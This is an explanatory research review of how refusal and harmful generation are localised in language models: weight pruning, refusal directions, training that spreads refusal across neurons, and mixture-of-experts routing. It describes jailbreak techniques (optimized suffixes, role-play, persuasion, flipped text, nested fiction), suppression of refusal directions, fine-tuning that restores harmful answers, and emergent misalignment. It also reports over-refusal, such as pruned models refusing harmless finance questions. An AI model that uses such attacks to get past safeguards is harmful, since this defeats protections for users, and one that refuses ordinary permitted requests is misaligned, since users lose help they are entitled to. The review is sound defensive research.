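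For almost all pairs of categories, removing the weights chosen for one also reduced harmful answers in the other. For example, removing weights chosen from malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights chosen for different harms overlapped substantially, while the sets chosen for malware and for trivia questions had almost no weights in common. Some of the weights that harmful answers depend on therefore seem to be shared across subjects.

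This is generalization to new subjects, whereas the sparsity hypothesis concerns generalization to new disguises. The two are related because an attacker can exploit subjects that refusal training covers thinly as well as gaps in the disguises it covers, and editing shared parameters may help with both.

### What safety training changes

Orgad and colleagues call harmful generation separable when pruning can reduce it sharply without much loss of other abilities. They found it more separable in safety-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. When trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by at most five points, pruning lowered harmfulness under prefilling by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 47.5% in the pretrained version. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-14B, at 96.3% and 93.5%, but the pretrained Qwen already refused or added warnings 48% of the time, so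 its pretraining data may have included examples of refusal.

Olmo-3-7B allows a more detailed comparison because its developers released versions from successive stages of training. The table shows how much pruning reduced harmfulness on the tuning requests when trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by up to ten points.

| Stage of training | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
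|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by strengthening refusal, so disabling refusal removed much of the benefit. After DPO, pruning also impaired the model's ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training first teaches the model to block harmful answers, and later concentrates the ability to produce them in a small set of weights that can be removed.

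Mistral-7B-Instruct fits the first half of this account. Its developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. Within the same ten-point limit, pruning lowered its harmfulness by 90.4% under prefilling but by only 39.7% with refusal disabled. Instruction training alone therefore did not make harmful generation separable. Hasan and colleagues had also found that pruning had little effect on an older Mistral model, though they used a quite different method to choose which weights to remove.

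Even so, the evidence that safety training increases separability is incomplete. Separability in Olmo had already increased during training on long texts, before fine-tuning began. Each later version had also had more training overall, so the comparison can't distinguish the effect of DPO from that of additional training. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment is needed to settle this.

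### What the edit costs

Most benchmark scores fell only slightly after pruning. Llama's trivia accuracy, for example, dropped from 68% to 64%. Instruction following fell the most, and when Orgad and colleagues read the responses, they found that the pruned models had become more cautious and tended to refuse too much.

The problem was worst near sensitive subjects. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but Qwen2.5-14B now began 73% of its replies with an apology. Pruned models also refused to discuss harm. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, Qwen2.5-14B refused 1% of the time before pruning and 99% of the time afterwards.

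The models kept their understanding. When the researchers supplied the first few words of an explanation, the pruned Llama's explanations scored 4.18 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for the original. But a user who is refused gets no benefit from that understanding, so at least for Llama, the edit does not meet the sparsity hypothesis's condition on over-refusal.

Fine-tuning can also partly undo the edit. Training on 30 harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, but a judge model still found their answers useless to an attacker more often than those of unpruned models with the same fine-tuning. The edit therefore mainly protects against people who can send prompts but cannot retrain the model.

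### How a bad habit spreads

Orgad and colleagues used the same method on emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They worked with three sets of training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. For each one, they followed these steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 examples.
2. Collect the copy's answers to 1,000 other prompts from the same set.
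3. Use those answers to find the weights that support the bad behaviour but not general ability.
4. Remove these weights from the original model, then fine-tune it on the 5,000 examples.

The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones, but showed it on other subjects less often. Removing weights found with one dataset often limited this spread when the model was trained on another. Removing random weights did not, and removing the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally, so compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment seem to be different failures. Pruning sometimes had side effects, such as a marked loss of coding ability in Qwen2.5-14B when the data concerned extreme sports.

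This result is relevant to refusal because it separates learning a behaviour from generalizing it. If generalizing refusal to new attacks also depends on a small set of weights, pruning could remove those weights and leave refusal of familiar attacks intact. A developer who tested only the familiar attacks would miss the damage. No one has yet shown that refusal works this way.

### One refusal direction or several

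Researchers studying activations have made a similar claim that refusal is concentrated. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one refusal direction, of the kind that Chhabra and Khalili tracked through pruning, and called it necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

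Concentrating refusal in one direction is different from making it depend on a few weights, because a direction combines the values of many activations, and many weights can contribute to it. Both could still make refusal fragile by making it depend on one signal.

Arditi and colleagues also found that a text-only jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction. In a small Qwen model, an optimized suffix weakened the direction until the activations resembled those for harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix. A random suffix of the same length left the direction strong. This is some evidence that concentrated refusal is vulnerable to prompts as well as to edits, but it comes from one suffix and one model.

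Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal and related responses, including refusals of crime-related requests, replies to incomplete questions and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Each type had its own direction. A typical pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

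Adding any of the 11 directions made a model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, usually nearly 100% of the time. The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection, a professional disclaimer or a statement that the model has no body, than in how often the model refused. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues traced this pattern to a small core of features common to all types and a long tail of features specific to a few.

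The suppression tests are harder to interpret. In one, suppressing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of that type but left many others. In another, on a pooled set of prompts, suppressing the same direction reversed at most about 14% of refusals in any of the three models, while suppressing a direction drawn from all 11 types had a broad effect. Both results suggest that one type's direction captures only part of refusal, but they differ on how much.

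Some of the disagreement between studies may come from what they count as refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that a single direction could capture refusals of harmful requests across tasks, whereas mistaken refusals of harmless requests varied by task and needed more dimensions. The model also matters. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that could remove refusal while leaving the text coherent. The most effective direction that preserved coherence changed only 4% of refusals on new requests.

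Researchers also disagree about whether safety depends on separate parts of the network. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the directions with the strongest influence on safety also affected usefulness. This does not necessarily contradict Orgad and colleagues, who excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary answers. A mechanism can share most of its parts with the rest of the model and still have a few essential parts of its own.

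### Concentrated refusal and concentrated harm

Refusal and harmful generation can each depend on a small part of a model, with nearly opposite consequences for safety. If refusal depends on a small part, an attacker needs to defeat only that part, and the rest of the model can still interpret the request and write the answer. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

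When harmful generation is concentrated in a few parameters, a developer can make one small edit that works against many attacks. To refuse, the model has to recognize a harmful request however it is disguised. But every successful jailbreak ends with the model writing a harmful answer, and an edit to the parameters that produce such answers doesn't depend on recognizing the request. This may be why the edit by Orgad and colleagues worked against suffixes, translation and encoding, even though it was made without examples of these attacks.

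Refusal also depends on a smaller span of layers than harmful generation does. Orgad and colleagues found that disrupting refusal in five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16% of each model, had as much effect as disrupting it throughout the model. For harmful generation, disrupting a quarter of the model in consecutive layers never matched the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. The weights essential to harmful answers are therefore few but spread across many layers.

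For a developer, how many of a model's weights are zero matters less than which behaviours the model keeps when a few weights are removed. Wei and colleagues suggested making the weights behind refusal harder to isolate. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) has a similar aim and trains models whose refusal is less concentrated.

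## Training a model to spread refusal across more neurons

If refusal is fragile because it depends on a small part of a model, developers could try to spread it out. They would expect the model to refuse new attacks more reliably when more of its parts contribute to refusal, which is roughly the opposite of the sparsity hypothesis. Theory offers some support for this, because a linear rule that weights its cues evenly keeps working after an attacker deletes several of them.

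In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much each attention head in Llama-2 contributed to refusal, first on harmful requests and then on the same requests inside jailbreak prompts. Every attack reduced the total contribution of the eight most important heads, and different attacks weakened different heads. If many heads supported refusal, an attack that weakened a few of them might not stop the model from refusing.

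### Disabling neurons and retraining

The most direct test of this idea is Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's *Addition by Subtraction*. Their training method forces a model to learn to refuse without the neurons it normally uses:

1. Rank the neurons that refusal depends on, and freeze them so that training cannot change them.
2. Disable the most important fifth.
3. Train the rest of the model with DPO to prefer safe responses to harmful ones.
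4. Disable another fifth every 200 training steps, until all the ranked neurons are off.
5. After training, restore the disabled neurons.

The finished model has its original refusal neurons as well as whatever replaced them during training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko disabled the neurons gradually because disabling them all at once removes most of a model's refusal behaviour and some of its general ability, which makes retraining harder. They began with the most important neurons because a model that has lost only minor ones still refuses well and has little to relearn.

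They applied the method to four chat models that already had safety training: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-4B. The training data were 1,000 safety preferences from a public collection, 850 general instructions and 150 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python program. For the harmless prompts, the better response was the model's own answer and the worse one was a stock refusal, so the training also discouraged over-refusal directly.

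### Ten attacks that were not in the training data

The prompt attacks came from SORRY-Bench, which rewrites 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used ten of these, leaving out translations and encodings. Six rephrase the request as a question or role-play, or with slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms or misspellings. The other four try to persuade the model by citing an authority, an expert or evidence, or by presenting the request as innocent.

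The table shows the share of requests the models answered before and after training. The last two columns are averages of the published results for individual attacks.

| Model | All ten attacks | Six changes of wording or setting | Four kinds of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.6% → 13.2% | 25.8% → 11.1% | 65.2% → 16.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.3% → 17.8% | 41.6% → 16.9% | 58.4% → 19.2% |
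| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.1% → 33.0% | 36.8% → 23.5% | 77.4% → 47.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 68.8% → 27.2% | 52.2% → 9.8% | 93.6% → 53.2% |

Every attack became less effective against every model, although persuasion still worked on Qwen more than half the time. The training data contained no examples made with these attacks, but the models' original developers may have trained against some of them, so not all of the attacks may have been unseen.

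Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not report how often the models answered the plain requests, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more harmful requests of every kind rather than from recognizing disguises. The attack closest to a plain request rewords an instruction as a question. The share of these questions that Gemma answered fell by 7 percentage points, compared with 31 points for the other nine attacks, so it seems to have improved mainly on disguised requests. For Qwen, the share fell by 37 points on the questions and 42 points on the other attacks, so most of its improvement could be a general increase in refusal.

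Over-refusal hardly changed. It rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma, stayed at 4% in Llama-3.2-3B, and fell from 5% to 1% in Llama-3-8B and from 3% to 1% in Qwen. But the test had only 100 prompts, so each percentage point is one prompt. The test prompts and the 150 harmless look-alikes used in training also came from the same benchmark, XSTest, so a model could do well on the unseen prompts by learning what XSTest prompts are usually like. Harmless prompts from another source would have been a better test.

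General ability also held up fairly well. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by −3.7 to +3.0 points, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can still write a long, useful answer.

### Did spreading refusal cause the improvement?

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained several variants of Gemma and ran a neuron-removal test on each. Over several rounds, the test removes the neurons that refusal seems to depend on, then takes the highest StrongREJECT score for each prompt. A lower score means safer answers.

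| Version of Gemma | Score after neuron removal |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 |
| Preference training only | 0.52 |
| Preference training with random neurons disabled | 0.50 |
| Refusal neurons disabled all at once | 0.38 |
| Refusal neurons disabled gradually (full method) | 0.23 |

Disabling the refusal neurons during training clearly helped the model withstand their removal later. But Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test the variants against the ten prompt attacks. Preference training alone might have produced much of Gemma's drop from 41.6% to 13.2%, so the experiment does not show that spreading refusal caused the drop.

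They also did not directly measure how widely refusal had spread, but inferred it from the models' resistance to damage. The test in the table ranks neurons in the same way as the training method, but two other tests give the inference some support. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 0.84 to 0.03 on a different neuron-removal test, and from 0.75 to 0.05 with the refusal direction suppressed.

A comparison with two other defences gives a further reason to doubt that prompt robustness depends on distributed refusal. Circuit Breaker trains a model to divert internal states that would lead to a harmful answer. DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, retrains refusal while randomly removing the refusal direction at different layers and tokens, so that the model learns to refuse without it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested all three methods on Llama-3-8B:

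| Defence | Prompt attacks answered | Neuron removal, same ranking as in training | Neuron removal, different ranking | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 5% |
| DeepRefusal | 21.8% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 48% |
| Circuit Breaker | 16.1% | 0.16 | 0.79 | 4% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 17.8% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1% |

Circuit Breaker did slightly better than Addition by Subtraction on the prompt attacks, but one of the neuron-removal tests almost completely defeated it. A model can therefore resist these prompts even if its refusal does not survive the loss of a few neurons. Circuit Breaker may work for the same reason as the pruning edit by Orgad and colleagues, since both target the production of harmful answers.

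DeepRefusal withstood both kinds of neuron removal but refused almost half of the harmless prompts, even though its training data included examples from the benchmark those prompts came from. Xie, Zhang and colleagues had reported that it lowered attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, some of them unseen. On the SORRY-Bench attacks, the reduction was only about 55%.

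The comparison with W-DOOR is more favourable to Addition by Subtraction. W-DOOR, a defence that combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful knowledge, lowered Gemma's average on the prompt attacks only from 41.6% to 35.4% and raised over-refusal to 9%. So further safety training does not always bring large gains, but the two methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of disabling neurons.

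### Randomly switching off parts of the model

Huang and colleagues used a simpler method that does not require ranking neurons. They retrained four chat models on 256 harmful instructions, using each model's own replies as the target, while randomly switching off about half of the attention heads in every layer. This is a form of dropout, a standard technique that keeps a network from relying too heavily on any one part. They kept every head on during training with harmless instructions.

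After retraining, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed important heads, which suggests that refusal had spread. The models also resisted three methods of generating jailbreak prompts that had not been used to create training examples. One of these methods had worked on every request to all four original models, but it worked on at most 4% of requests to the retrained models. Qwen-2 remained the most vulnerable. Under one version of another attack, 21% of its answers were harmful, down from 100%.

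Their test of over-refusal was stronger than Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's because it used harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which had not supplied training data. The retrained models refused about as often as the originals. The rate rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three, so general caution does not explain the gains. (The high rate for Llama-2 reflects how difficult these prompts are.)

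However, Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with models retrained on the same data without dropout. That control would show whether dropout caused the difference. Dropout is a plausible cause because the models were mostly learning to repeat their own replies, so the data alone might not have changed them much. It also matters whether the attack prompts were optimized again for the retrained models.

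Such a control exists for neuron removal, and it suggests that ordinary retraining can provide much of the protection. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combined both approaches by retraining a model to refuse while disabling the 8,000 neurons that contributed most to refusal and applying dropout to the rest. Before retraining, an attacker needed to remove 183 neurons from Qwen2.5-7B to weaken refusal to a set threshold. After retraining, the attacker needed to remove 8,004.

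In the main neuron-removal test, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 279 of 313 harmful requests, and the model trained with the full method answered 9. Models trained with plain fine-tuning, or with only one of the two kinds of disruption, answered between 21 and 38, so most of the improvement did not require the full method. Preference training alone helped much less on Gemma, so the benefit of disabling neurons may depend on the training data and the model.

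When Xie, Shi and colleagues disabled 1,000 neurons during training instead of 8,000, the model answered none of the 313 harmful requests in the main test. It also answered only 32.5% of harmless ones, so the first result overstates its safety. The model trained with 8,000 disabled answered all the harmless requests. On XSTest, it refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts, up from 76.5% for the original model, while refusals of safe prompts rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%.

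They tested harmful instructions placed inside images, but no text jailbreaks. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 158 of 313 such requests. Their method lowered this to 0, but so did a standard form of safety training. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, their method lowered the number from 267 to 1, while standard safety training left it at 265. The LLaVA result is weaker evidence for distributed refusal than it first appears, because the retrained model refused only 5.5% of the plainly unsafe prompts on XSTest. It may be avoiding harmful answers to the image requests for some reason other than refusal.

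### Robust refusal from a few neurons

Other researchers have made models more resistant to jailbreaks by relying more on a small set of neurons. *Tripwire* (2026) describes a defence that needs no retraining. It identifies safety-specific neurons and holds them at their average values on harmful requests, which triggers the refusal behaviour the model has already learned. Across four models and four attacks, the defence lowered the average attack success rate to at most 2.0%.

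*Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) takes a similar approach but retrains the model. To preserve general ability, it updates only the neurons that store safety knowledge and the pathways that activate them. The paper also covers four attacks.

Someone who can edit the model could probably remove these defences easily. But most people who try to jailbreak a chat model can only send it prompts, and a strong signal from a few neurons may be enough to stop them. The weakness that Huang and colleagues found might come more from how easily a prompt can suppress the important heads than from how few of them there are.

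### How the training method changes where refusal happens

Developers may also unintentionally change how widely refusal is spread across neurons when they choose a training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They started from base models, which avoids the uncertainty about earlier safety training that affects the other studies.

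The first method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added written reasoning before each reply about whether the request was safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which is similar to DPO but does not need a second copy of the model as a reference.

To locate refusal, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced the output of one part with its output on the harmless prompt, and calculated

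effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful),

where L measures how strongly the model favours starting its reply with a refusal. An effect of 1 means that replacing this one part made the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt, and 0 means that it made no difference. A negative effect means that the part had been working against refusal.

The table shows where refusal happened, the attack success rate on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts that were not in the training data, and over-refusal on XSTest.

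| Model and training | Parts with the largest effects | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | One attention head, working against refusal | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama, with reasoning | One MLP layer | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | Spread across MLP layers | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, supervised | Spread evenly | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | Uneven, mostly MLP layers | 38.6% | 0.8% |
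| Gemma, ORPO | Spread evenly | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, supervised | MLP layers | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | MLP layers | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | MLP layers | 18.8% | 32.0% |

The Llama results fit the idea that spreading refusal helps, but the Gemma results do not. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly in Gemma, where every part tested had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47, yet jailbreaks succeeded 13 times as often after supervised fine-tuning as after ORPO. Training with reasoning spread refusal less evenly than supervised fine-tuning did, but it made Gemma somewhat harder to jailbreak and almost eliminated over-refusal. So how evenly a model spreads refusal is a poor guide to how well it resists new prompts.

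ORPO produced the lowest attack success rate in all three models, regardless of where refusal happened. The training method may explain this, but the training data also differed. Supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 general prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used a different set of 11,179 because it needed pairs of responses. If that set had a larger share of safety prompts, the data could explain part of the difference in attack success rate.

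Nguyen, Dras and Naseem examined individual parts only within the five layers that affected refusal most, so refusal could be spread evenly within those layers and still be concentrated in one section of the network.

They suggested that supervised models are vulnerable to role-play and similar framings because their refusal relies on attention heads, which are sensitive to particular words. That could be true of Llama, which answered 65% of role-play requests after supervised fine-tuning. But supervised Gemma, where refusal was evenly spread, still answered roughly 50 to 60% of requests with this kind of framing. Each type of attack had only 60 prompts, so these figures are rough.

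Distributed refusal may also be harder to correct. When Nguyen, Dras and Naseem shifted the activations of several layers in the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, and attack success on a sample of 250 jailbreaks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The same kind of change to a single attention head raised over-refusal slightly, from 30.8% to 33.2%.

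## Comparing existing models by expert routing and by size

Researchers can also test the sparsity hypothesis by comparing existing models that differ in size or in how many of their parameters they use at a time. This costs much less than training new models, but these models also differ in many other ways.

### How a router picks experts

In each layer of a dense language model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that chooses among them. For each token, the layer follows these steps:

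1. The router computes a score for every expert from the token's activations.
2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
3. The layer runs the k experts with the largest weights and skips the rest.
4. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer outputs 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's.

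A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token but keeps all of them. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, has 20.3 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion on each token. A dense model pruned to 82% sparsity would use about the same share, but it would have only those parameters to store what it learned. The argument that sparsity leaves less room for incidental cues therefore does not apply to a mixture of experts, which has about as much room as a dense model of the same total size.

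Routing adds another way for refusal to fail. Disguising a harmful request changes its tokens, and this can change which experts process it. If safety training built refusal mainly into the experts that process undisguised requests, a disguised request might bypass them.

### Whether harmful prompts use different experts

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared routing on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, OLMoE and Mixtral). They measured how often the router ranked each expert first over the last five tokens of a prompt, then subtracted the expert's frequency on harmless prompts from its frequency on harmful ones.

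The table gives the entropy of these differences, measured without a system prompt. Lower entropy means that fewer experts account for most of the difference.

| Model | Experts used per layer | Entropy, first choice only | Entropy, all chosen experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

The difference in first-choice experts was concentrated in a few experts in GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE but spread across experts in Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest that when a model has only a few large experts, each must do varied work, whereas many small experts can specialize. Mixtral's developers had also found that its experts did not specialize by subject.

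Routing looks much less concentrated when all the chosen experts are counted. In GPT-OSS-20B, the four chosen experts together hold 15% of the router's weight on average, compared with the 12.5% they would hold if all 32 experts had equal weight. The top expert has 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so counting only the top expert exaggerates small differences in weight.

Routing on harmful and harmless prompts also overlaps heavily. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) compared routing on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in five mixture-of-experts models. In all five, harmful prompts needed somewhat fewer experts to cover 90% of the routing, with a difference ranging from 2% of the model's experts in Mixtral to 7% in OLMoE. But four to seven of the ten most-used experts were the same for both kinds of prompt. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different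 collections, so differences in style may explain part of the gap.

An expert that processes many harmful prompts does not necessarily contribute to refusal. It might handle imperative verbs, which are common in harmful requests, while a rarely used expert determines whether the model refuses. Siddiky and colleagues therefore also ranked experts by how sensitive the model's prediction loss was to the router weights that select them. In 24 of 25 comparisons, disabling experts chosen by sensitivity affected refusal more than disabling the same number chosen by frequency. In OLMoE, disabling the experts chosen by frequency even made the model refuse more often.

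The 25 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse five models and overlapping sets of experts. The sensitivity score is also only an indirect guide to the experts behind refusal, because it measures how well a model predicts the text of the prompt, not whether it refuses. Still, knowing which experts harmful prompts use clearly does not show where refusal happens. Marbut and colleagues similarly found that large routing differences in OLMoE and Mixtral were no better than chance at identifying experts that strongly influence refusal.

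### Training the experts that jailbreaks activate

Ordinary safety training may teach a mixture of experts to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, without changing the experts that would have answered. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, called this an alignment shortcut and designed a method, RASA, to prevent it:

1. Pair plain harmful requests that the model refuses with jailbreak versions that it answers.
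2. For each expert, subtract the share of plain requests that activate it from the share of jailbreaks that do.
3. Freeze the router and train the experts with the largest differences, about 10 to 15% of each layer, to refuse the jailbreaks.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat jailbreaks more like the plain requests.

Liang and colleagues trained on one of three attack families (flipped text, nested fiction and persuasion) and tested on the other two, which comes close to a test of unseen attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that received a harmless response before and after training, along with over-refusal on XSTest. The models are OLMoE and Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer.

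| Model | Training attack | Harmless responses, training attack | Harmless responses, average of other two | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Flipped text | 47% → 100% | 17.0% → 19.0% | 17% → 12% |
| OLMoE | Nested fiction | 10% → 100% | 35.5% → 27.0% | 17% → 12% |
| OLMoE | Persuasion | 24% → 100% | 28.5% → 48.5% | 17% → 24% |
| Qwen3 | Flipped text | 4% → 100% | 6.5% → 34.0% | 5% → 12% |
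| Qwen3 | Nested fiction | 4% → 100% | 6.5% → 10.5% | 5% → 9% |
| Qwen3 | Persuasion | 9% → 100% | 4.0% → 3.0% | 5% → 16% |

Training almost eliminated harmful answers under the attack it covered but generalized poorly to the others. On unseen attacks, the trained model did worse than the original in six of the 12 individual comparisons, although Liang and colleagues describe consistent improvements.

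How RASA chooses experts may explain the weak transfer. The plain request and the jailbreak have the same harmful content, so an expert that responds only to the jailbreak is probably responding to the disguise. Training that expert to refuse could teach the model to recognize one disguise, an incidental cue. In OLMoE, 86 to 96% of the experts RASA chose were in the first four of 16 layers, where activations are still close to the input text.

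Comparisons with broader training support this explanation. The next table shows OLMoE after training different parts of the model on flipped text alone.

| Parts trained | Flipped text | Nested fiction | Persuasion | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% | 62% |
| Experts chosen by RASA | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 66% |
| Experts chosen at random | 100% | 96% | 84% | 34% | 73% |
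| All parameters | 99% | 100% | 98% | 72% | 19% |

Refusal training on all the parameters carried over almost perfectly to unseen attacks, but mostly because the model refused nearly everything and lost much of its mathematical ability. Training randomly chosen experts produced a model that gave harmless responses to most unseen attacks and kept its mathematical ability, though it refused twice as many harmless requests as the original. This was an unusually good case, since over-refusal reached as much as 93% in other runs with random experts. The choice of which experts to train made the difference here.

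Liang and colleagues also found direct evidence for the shortcut they suspected, in which ordinary training relies partly on rerouting. When they made the fully trained OLMoE process jailbreaks with the original model's routing, harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61%. With RASA, they fell only to 94–96%. Despite the shortcut, refusal still generalized to the two unseen attack families, where the fully trained model did best.

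Training RASA on all three attacks raised the share of harmless responses to at least 98% against each in both models. It also worked on requests from a different collection, but those requests used the same three attack families. Against a multi-turn attack, RASA without multi-turn training raised OLMoE's share of harmless responses only from 0% to 20%.

### Training the experts that every token uses

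Some mixture-of-experts models also contain shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trained only these experts, so that a disguised request could not bypass the new refusal behaviour by changing the routing. It used DPO on a public set of safety preferences and changed at most 0.25% of each model's parameters. The test jailbreaks came from other collections.

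| Model | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% |

The training helped on jailbreaks in every model, but much less than on plain requests. In DeepSeekMoE, for instance, it removed 86% of harmful answers to plain requests and 33% of those to jailbreaks. Because no request can bypass a shared expert, this gap makes it unlikely that bypassed experts are the main reason refusal fails on jailbreaks. Meng and colleagues measured attack success and general ability, which would not show a rise in over-refusal.

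### Dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same training

None of these experiments includes a dense model. A fair comparison would require giving a dense model and a mixture of experts the same safety training, then testing both on an attack family excluded from that training. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for chat models. An earlier benchmark, *MoE-RBench* (2024), compared the two kinds of language model on safety and robustness.

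The closest controlled comparison concerns image classifiers. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) applied the same adversarial training to dense and mixture-of-experts models that used the same amount of compute. The mixture-of-experts models were more robust to small, deliberately chosen pixel changes, both before and after that training.

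Their theoretical analysis shows when routing could do harm. It uses a smoothed model in which every expert contributes a little, and bounds how fast the output can change as the input changes. With two experts that the router weights equally, routing adds

¼ × |f₁ − f₂| × ‖s₁ − s₂‖

to the bound, where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are the router's weight vectors for them. If one expert favours refusal and the other favours an answer, a small change in wording could therefore reverse the decision. If the experts agree, the term is zero and a change of routing does little harm. In the experiments, attacks often changed the routing without making the mixtures of experts less robust than the dense models, which suggests that many experts did similar work.

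But a mixture of experts with the same computing cost as a dense model has more parameters, so its advantage may come from its size. Puigcerver and colleagues had a reason to expect this, citing a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke on functions with P parameters that memorize N data points in D dimensions. By this theorem, the greatest rate at which such a function's output changes must be at least on the order of √(ND/P). Extra parameters lower this minimum, which makes a smoother fit possible but not certain. This argument for more parameters is nearly the reverse of the argument for sparsity.

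### Model size and adversarial training

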